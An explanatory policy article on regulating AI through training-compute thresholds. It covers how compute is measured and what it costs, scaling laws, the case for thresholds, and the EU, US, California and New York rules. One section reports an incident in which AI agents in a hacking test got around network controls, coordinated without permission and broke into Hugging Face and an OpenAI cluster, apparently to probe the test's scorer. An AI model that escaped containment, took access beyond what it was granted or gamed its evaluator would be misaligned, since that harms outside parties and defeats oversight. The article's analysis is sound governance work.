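# Regulating Large AI Training Runs Rather Than AI Applications

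## What a training run is and how its size is measured

Compute-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) bases a developer's legal duties on how much computing power it used to train a model, not on how people use the model. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, presumes that a model able to do many different tasks poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). Such a cutoff is usually called a compute threshold. A 2023 US executive order set one for reporting that was ten times higher. In the mild form of this regulation, a developer that crosses the threshold must notify a regulator, test the model and protect it against theft. The strict form bans crossing it. Opponents would rather regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, or the companies that build it. The disagreement depends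 partly on technical facts about how developers make these models and what the operations consist of.

### From data to product

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure that engineers fix in advance. To set the parameters during training, a computer runs a piece of data through the model, measures the error in the output, calculates whether to raise or lower each parameter to reduce that error, and adjusts them all slightly. A training run is the whole process of repeating these steps many times. Its long first stage, pre-training, usually takes most of the computing.

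Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one such run in unusual detail. Meta's engineers collected text from before the end of 2023 and removed duplicates and sites with a lot of personal information. About half of the final mix was general knowledge and a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, with code and multilingual text making up the rest. They split the text into tokens, fragments that average just under four characters in English, and trained a model with 405 billion parameters to predict each token from the ones before it. They trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and adjusted the whole model after every 16 million, which makes about a million adjustments.

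The pre-trained model could continue a text but could not yet follow instructions as an assistant should. It learned to do this in post-training, which covers all training after pre-training. Over several rounds, Meta's engineers trained the model on sample instructions with good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. They also taught it to use software tools, improved its coding and reasoning, and built in safety measures. All this took little extra computing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that the supervised fine-tuning used about 1% as much computing as pre-training. It also gives a figure of roughly 20% of total computing for post-training in R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so whether a law should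 count this stage matters more than it once did.

Once a model is trained, firms can build it into applications, which are products or uses of AI in a particular setting, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, or a tool that ranks job applicants. Thousands of applications can use the same model. Every answer an application gives also uses some computing, called inference compute, but running the model this way does not change its parameters.

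Laws can apply at four points in this chain: the chips, the training run, the finished model and the application. A government can restrict who buys advanced chips, or require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent large numbers of them. It can require notice of a large training run, attach conditions to it, or forbid it. It can require tests, security measures and incident reports for the finished model. It can also regulate an application, such as automated hiring, regardless of the model used. Hardware controls have the most effect on pre-training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, because that stage needs so much compute and data.

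Regulators who act early also have little information. They can learn almost nothing from a chip sale about what the chips will be used for. Just before a training run, the developer knows the model's size and design, but nobody can test it yet, and Erben and colleagues concede that a notice at that point may be of limited value for assessing risk. Some harms depend on the setting in which a model is used, so Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), still want rules against discrimination in hiring or education to apply to the application as well as to the model.

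Llama 3 is a general-purpose model that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Narrow AI does one kind of task. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, for example, entirely by having it play the board game Go against itself. It beat every earlier Go program and has no other use. A large training run does not by itself make a model general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat training above 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign of generality. Yet they class an example weather model trained with 10^24 operations as narrow. A speech-transcription model trained with the same number of operations also falls outside the definition, even though it produces text.

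### Operations and operations per second

The size of a training run is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations in the run. Chip makers advertise FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works rather than how many operations it performs in total.

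People easily confuse a total number of operations with a number of operations per second, since "FLOPs" can stand for either. A law firm's client note, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which is a speed rather than a total. The mistake matters in legal drafting because a statute may need both measures. Heim and Koessler point out that the 2023 US order used a total for training runs and a speed for computing clusters.

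### Two ways to count

An engineer who knows the hardware can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their top speed, and their utilisation, which is the share of top speed that they actually reached:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Heim and Koessler give the simplest case, a single Nvidia A100 chip running for a week. The chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and a week has 604,800 seconds, so at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Real runs are slower because chips wait for data to arrive from memory and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%. At 40% of top speed, the chip would perform about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a week and need about 2,500 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

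A chip's top speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed. Erben and colleagues report that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever the precision.

The other method works from the model's design and needs no information about the hardware:

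training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. For Llama 3, 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure Meta reports.

Meta's hardware figures allow a rough check of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP total. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, and for most of the run got about 400 trillion FLOP/s from each, or 41% of the peak. If all of them had run at that rate throughout, training would have taken 67 days, or 26 million chip-hours. That falls within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as the usual length of a leading run, so the two methods are roughly consistent.

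They do not always agree so well. The shortcut assumes that every parameter helps process every token, but a "mixture-of-experts" model sends each token through only part of the network. For such models the count should use only the active parameters, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does. The shortcut also leaves out the computing used to make the training data. In the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, the search that produced each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP by Erben and colleagues' figures, and training on that move took only about 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would miss more than 99% of the computing.

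Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts an error of 30%. Both margins are small compared with a tenfold gap between thresholds, but either could determine the status of a model close to a threshold.

### What the totals cost

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of training runs at the European and American thresholds. He assumed H100 chips doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, for $2 per chip-hour. The table extends his calculation to 10^24 and repeats it for 16-bit arithmetic, at a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Erben and colleagues describe 16-bit arithmetic as the public industry standard. The last column shows how long a cluster as large as Meta's would need for each run.

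| Training compute | Chip-hours, 8-bit | Cost, 8-bit | Chip-hours, 16-bit | Cost, 16-bit | Days on 16,384 chips, 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 FLOP | 350,000 | $0.7 million | 700,000 | $1.4 million | 2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.5 million | $7 million | 7 million | $14 million | 18 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 35 million | $69 million | 70 million | $140 million | 179 |

Heim and Koessler estimate almost the same costs, $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, using a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour that they call rather optimistic. Their estimate also seems to assume 8-bit arithmetic. At that price, $70 million buys 39 million chip-hours, and to complete 10^26 operations in those hours, each chip would have to sustain 72% of its 16-bit peak, well above what Meta achieved. A 16-bit run costs closer to twice as much.

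All of these figures cover only chip rental for the final run and exclude staff, earlier experiments and post-training. Clark adds 50% for bugs and cluster failures, which brings the cost of a 10^26-operation run to $104 million. Using older chips would not reduce the cost. He estimates that a run on A100s would take about 150 million chip-hours and cost $119 million, even at 80 cents an hour and a generous 60% utilisation. These prices date from around 2024 and will fall, since the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, according to an estimate that Heim and Koessler cite.

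GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). *UberWeb* estimates that Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 1.7 × 10^24. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times the compute, because its developers trained it on 120 times as many tokens. A model's parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the size of its training run. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

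### Scaling laws

Developers pay for larger runs because a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, provided methods and data are held fixed. This regularity is called a scaling law. A language model's error, or loss, is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by a roughly similar proportion, so each further reduction of that size takes ten times as much compute as the last. Across 231 language models in data reproduced by Erben and colleagues, larger runs also tend to reach lower error. The scaling law holds only for fixed methods and data because a better algorithm or cleaner data can reach the same error with less compute. It also relates compute only to prediction error, which does not directly measure a model's ability to do harm.

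*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta used scaling laws to design Llama 3. The team first trained a series of small models, from 40 million to 16 billion parameters, on budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. It tried several model sizes within each budget. Larger models had to be trained on fewer tokens, and the lowest error came at an intermediate size. The best number of tokens grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.53. Extrapolating this relationship to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four thousand times the largest trial budget, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

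The team also forecast how the large model would score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions. It first used the small runs to relate compute to the model's error on the correct answers. It then used those runs and the older, larger Llama 2 models to relate that error to the share of questions answered correctly. The forecast was only slightly too low. Meta could therefore estimate the size of the run and the model's score on at least one test before paying for the training.

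## The case for putting the largest training runs under scrutiny

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, so a law can impose duties before there is a finished model to test. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early proposal of this kind. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or by evading human control. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to know before training whether the rules would cover a planned model. Developers could not learn this by testing the finished model's behaviour, so the paper suggested starting with models that use a very large amount of compute. It cited an estimate of 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used by then.

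The contributors, who included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, admitted that their definition was too imprecise for a statute. One of them, Sara Hooker of the research lab Cohere For AI, later published a critique of compute thresholds.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why a government might focus on compute rather than the other things a developer needs. Anyone can copy published data and algorithms at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and capacity in use by one person is unavailable to anyone else. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts of power. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML can build. A government can therefore find, count and withhold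 compute more easily than data or ideas. Several people worked on both papers, and Lennart Heim also co-wrote the main defence of compute thresholds, so these works do not independently confirm one another.

### Why the model and not only the product

In most industries, the law regulates products by banning the sale of goods that fail a specification or by making manufacturers liable for harm. Sastry and colleagues expect AI law to do the same, but they argue that this would not protect people from the most severe risks.

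If a model has a dangerous ability, every application built on it may give users access to that ability. A regulator who watches only hospitals, banks and power grids will miss the other applications. The developer may not know what to guard against, because users keep discovering abilities after release. For example, Anderljung and colleagues note that models solved problems better when users told them to reason step by step.

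Copies of a model are also hard to trace. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who obtains the model's weights (the file of trained parameters) can run it without paying to train it. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, and within a week other people had posted them on public websites. The next month researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Rules about use still bind a law-abiding company that downloads such a file, but they do little to restrain a criminal group or a hostile state.

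Thieves can also take the weights before release. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that no AI company at the time had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop organised cybercriminals. He argues that governments cannot wait for evidence of a model's capabilities, which often arrives only after training, when someone could already have stolen the model.

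Some harms would also spread far beyond where someone used the model. If a model designed a new pathogen, the design could circulate no matter how small or obscure the application was. Sastry and colleagues warned in February 2024 that a model used only inside its developer's offices could pose such risks, and that the danger might even be greater there because the model could have easier access to private code and its own weights.

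However, rules for models cannot replace rules for uses. Anderljung and colleagues point out that harm often depends on circumstances that nobody can see during development. A model that writes persuasive text can help a company draft an internal memo or help a propagandist write disinformation.

### The Hugging Face incident

The warning about internal use was hypothetical in 2024. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The tests used agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its messaging system and a limited amount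 of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The main source was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it with its own agents until 20 July, a day after an internal security alert. An outside company had therefore suffered and announced the harm before the developer understood what its model had done.

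OpenAI also invited outside investigators. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

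METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information, and METR did not check OpenAI's own report. The two accounts support each other on the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI is the only source for events outside METR's remit, including what happened earlier in training and the later break-in at OpenAI.

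The earlier events matter here because, by OpenAI's account, the trouble began during training. In May 2026 the company was training new research models with reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. Some agents were already leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. An internal team noticed this behavior in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a news report on the company's technical findings, also says that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings.

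A law that applied only to products would not have covered the research model, because nobody was selling or using a product based on it. A duty triggered by pre-training compute could already have applied in May, since reinforcement learning normally comes after pre-training. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the guardrails on the company's public systems would have identified the activity as unsafe. If that is right, the safeguards were weaker inside the company, where a product law would not apply.

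The incident is an imperfect test of the argument. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI's commercial line, also took part and copied some private Hugging Face data into a public dataset. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, which suggests a very large training run, but the description does not give the number of operations needed for comparison with a legal threshold. The harm also happened during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind of test that supporters want a compute threshold to trigger. A duty to test powerful models could itself create danger unless the law also required developers to contain them during the tests.

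The incident supports overseeing models during development, but it doesn't show that regulators should use compute to choose which models to oversee. A rule that covered OpenAI because of its size as a company would have applied to the same tests.

### Choosing models by their compute

Heim and Koessler compare training compute with other things a law could measure and claim six advantages for it. Compute rises with a model's risk and with its developer's resources. Developers can measure it easily, know it before training starts, and cannot reduce it without making the model less capable. Outsiders can also verify it.

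Training compute is a single number that engineers can calculate with little effort. Data quality, by contrast, has many dimensions, and capability tests can quickly go out of date. Heim and Koessler would simplify the calculation further by counting only pre-training. They say that fine-tuning usually adds little compute, and that outside firms may fine-tune the same model many times, so a rule that counted every round would require constant new measurements and reports.

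That simplicity has a drawback. Post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, by Heim and Koessler's own figures. This stage is also not always small, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. Heim and Koessler would allow for the improvement indirectly, by setting the threshold with some margin and testing models after post-training.

A developer could try to avoid regulation by deliberately doing badly on a particular test, without making the model much weaker. Cutting compute to avoid regulation is less attractive because, with the same design and training method, less compute generally means a less capable model and so less risk. Heim and Koessler regard savings from better algorithms as natural progress, not evasion. That distinction matters when judging a developer's honesty, but it doesn't help a regulator whose threshold misses a dangerous model.

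Compute can also be estimated before training begins, whereas regulators can count users only after launch and test capabilities only once a model exists. Companies already make this estimate for large runs because they have to reserve thousands of chips and budget millions of dollars. A regulator can use the same estimate to require strong security from the first day of training.

Outsiders can check how much computing a training run used because many developers rent their chips. The cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, and it can report this without seeing the model's design or data. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, because it would be reporting on itself. Sastry and colleagues note that satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its computers are doing. To learn that, a regulator would need reports from the owner, which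 raises privacy concerns, and a way to distinguish AI work from the computers' other work.

Because training costs rise with compute, a high compute threshold applies mainly to companies that can afford lawyers and safety tests, and exempts most universities and small firms.

### From compute to danger

These practical advantages would matter little if compute were unrelated to risk. Heim and Koessler call this link the most important of the six features and perhaps the most controversial. They argue that more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, that lower error tends to improve its capabilities, and that greater capability tends to increase risk. A more capable model can help people do greater harm. People also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures affect more of them.

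The link between compute and error is the best supported, because it rests on scaling laws. Those laws describe past models, and Heim and Koessler accepted that compute could stop being a useful guide if developers moved to a different way of building AI or if pre-training became less important. They expected any such change to be gradual.

A model's capabilities do not improve as regularly as its error falls. On some tests, larger models did worse than smaller ones, though on some of these, even larger models did better again. Other abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives the example of arithmetic in GPT-3. Small versions scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct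 answer. Defenders of the idea that abilities appear suddenly reply that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

Sudden jumps in what models can do make it hard to predict from compute when a model will gain a particular ability. They also give regulators a reason to test each new record-sized model, since smaller models may have shown no sign of that ability.

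The step from capability to risk depends most on circumstances, including whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, how many people are willing and able to misuse it, and how well society copes with attacks and failures. Greater capability can also reduce some risks, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and may be harder to trick. Heim and Koessler say there is no data to show whether these reductions outweigh the added risks.

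Uncertainty accumulates with each link. For illustration, if each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and compute affected risk in no other way, the correlation between compute and risk in a simple linear model would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler call training compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

### A filter before closer tests

Heim and Koessler conclude that a crude measure such as training compute should trigger only inexpensive, provisional duties. They would therefore use a compute threshold as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Above the threshold, the developer would notify the regulator, which would then know which powerful models were coming. The developer would also have to pay to test what its model could do and assess the risks.

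The results of capability tests would then determine which safeguards the model needed. A law might set a capability threshold, for instance by requiring stronger protection for any model that gave real help with a cyberattack. Capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but they are harder to carry out and come later, so the law would use compute to select which models to test.

Because a developer cannot undo the theft of a model, Heim and Koessler accept that crossing the compute threshold may trigger security measures before the model is tested, provided that the developer can relax them if tests show they are unnecessary. They also accept using compute alone to decide whether a requirement applies when the threshold is high enough to affect only a few rich companies. Their example is a duty on the largest cloud providers to check who their customers are. Proposals to ban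 runs above a certain size go much further, because a ban would be based on a crude measure and would apply before anyone could test the model.

Other laws already use simple numbers to decide what needs closer scrutiny. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services. Regulators can use the number of users to identify where harm would affect the most people, although it does not prove that a platform is harmful. The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data on a large scale, and member states have set different numerical limits for what counts as large. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level and investigates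 further only if it does.

These examples support the two-stage design more than the choice of compute as the measure. The concentration of a contaminant is close to the cause of the harm, and the number of users directly measures a platform's reach. Training compute is further from harm than either. Two uncertain steps separate it from a model's capabilities, and another separates capabilities from risk. The EU's figure of 45 million users also describes a service that already exists, whereas an AI regulator who waited for a similar count could not act before release.

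Heim and Koessler would give the filter a limited role in AI law, saying that "most requirements should not hinge on the amount of training compute". They cite copyright and privacy as well as discrimination, which depends largely on how an organisation uses a system. A general-purpose model of any size can infringe copyright or privacy, so rules on both should cover all such models. Criminal law and the law on compensation for harm should also apply regardless of compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests, however, that courts could use compute as one piece of evidence on whether a developer should have foreseen the harm its model caused.

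### Sparing everyone below the line

A filter also saves money by leaving most developers alone. Belfield expected oversight of the largest runs to involve only five to ten companies, each with one or two such runs a year. He thought compliance would cost a small fraction of what development does. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to have reached 10^26 operations. Only a few models available in the EU had passed 10^25, and most of those figures were outside estimates.

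A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Renting the chips for a run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in 2024. If the price of computing keeps halving every 2.1 years, the same run will cost about $27 million by 2029. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 operations cost only about $14 million in 2024, which a well-funded start-up could afford. The argument that a threshold affects only giants is therefore stronger for the American threshold than for the European one, and it weakens for both as prices fall.

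*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares this burden with that of a law that ignores compute and looks only at dangerous capabilities. It appeared soon after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks. Without a compute threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model to find out whether it had dangerous capabilities. The largest companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. Most of the thousands of tests would be on models that nobody had reason to fear. Regulators could instead filter models by number of users or by impact, but they can measure these only after release.

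Transformer concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that a compute filter would miss. The cost saved by not testing models below the threshold must therefore be weighed against the expected harm from leaving them untested, which is the chance that one of them is dangerous multiplied by the harm that a test would have prevented. Because a pandemic or a major cyberattack could do enormous damage, the filter makes sense only if that chance is very low.

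Supporters think a dangerous capability that no model has had before would probably appear first in a very large training run, because the most capable language models were consistently among those trained with the most compute. The Hugging Face incident fits this expectation, although it is a single case. Smaller models may gain the same capability later as algorithms improve, but the delay gives developers and governments time to study it and prepare defences.

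The length of the delay depends on how fast algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, an ability that first needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 after about two and a half years. If someone stole or published the weights of the first model, as happened with LLaMA, others could have the ability within days.

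## What current laws and bills require above their compute lines

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted the mild form of compute regulation. Developers that exceed a compute threshold must tell a regulator or the public about their models and manage the risks those models pose, but none of these laws bans a training run because of its size. The laws differ most in how early these duties begin and in whether a government can stop a release.

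### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights against theft, and the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These models are much smaller than the leading language models, but they might help someone design a pathogen.

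The order only required companies to report information, so a company that did could still train and release any model. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. State legislators later reused the figure of 10^26 but not the biological threshold. Their laws apply only to general-purpose models, so a model trained only on DNA probably falls outside them at any size.

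### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes this of any model above the threshold. The developer can contest the presumption before the Commission with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because it has many users.

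A developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of a model meeting the EU AI Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will, according to recital 112 of the Act. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total training compute before pre-training starts.

All developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties usually begin at 10^23 operations, the Commission's marker for general-purpose models. Above 10^25, the developer must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It can show that it complies by following an approved code of practice. If it doesn't follow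 one, Article 55 requires it to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

The European count includes all compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Another firm that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than that. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model.

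These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which no American law in this section allows a regulator to do.

The Act is less clear about models that a company never releases. Its definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. A developer that plans to sell a model must still give notice before training ends. But OpenAI did not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a company in that position could argue that the Act does not apply.

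### California's two attempts

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which was stricter than any of the state laws that followed. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models made by fine-tuning one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the intended targets as models so advanced that they did not yet exist.

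Before training, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and the ability to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year.

The cost condition would have weakened the bill over time, because cheaper chips would have let developers do larger training runs without spending more than $100 million. The choice of number format could also have exempted a model, since a run of 10^26 operations in 2024 cost more than $100 million with 16-bit arithmetic but less with 8-bit arithmetic. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their cost and size rather than how people used them.

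Newsom then convened a group of experts whose work led to a milder bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the cost condition. The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer.

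SB 53 has two levels of duty. The first applies to every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. When releasing a new model, the developer must publish basic facts about it, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff for reporting them.

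A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it protects the model weights, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally. With each release, it must summarise its risk assessments and any part outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use.

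The law limits catastrophic risk to single incidents that threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Under SB 53, each company decides in its own framework what level of risk is too high. The state can penalise it for breaking that framework, so a vague framework is easier to obey than a demanding one. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller companies with duties to publish and report face no fine under that clause for ignoring them.

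The revenue condition also misses companies that have raised a lot of money but sell little. A new laboratory could spend hundreds of millions of investors' dollars on training and have to publish only the basic facts. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The legislature acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law, and it ordered a yearly review of the definitions.

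The Hugging Face break-in would have been hard to classify under the incident rules. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from it, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed by the leading laboratories had caused $1 billion in damage. The remaining part of the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got around network controls during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue over whether this was deception and whether the test was designed to provoke it. If the research model was above the 10^26 compute line, the duty to summarise risks from internal use applied more clearly, but those summaries can arrive months after the event.

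*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose enough for the government to check them. The report accepts that the state still needs better outside testing and fuller information about serious incidents. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the Office of Emergency Services.

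### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has changed since the legislature passed it in 2025. As first passed, it used SB 1047's combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, if they cost more than $5 million to train. It forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

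Governor Kathy Hochul considered the obligations too broad and vague. She signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It copies California's definitions almost word for word, including the revenue condition and the rule on later training. It drops the ban on unsafe releases and the separate rule for distilled models. A company could therefore train a small, capable model on the outputs of a huge one and argue that the small model's own training falls below 10^26.

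New York is stricter than California in other ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company, its main owners and people to contact, but includes nothing about a planned training run. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can add reporting requirements by regulation. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

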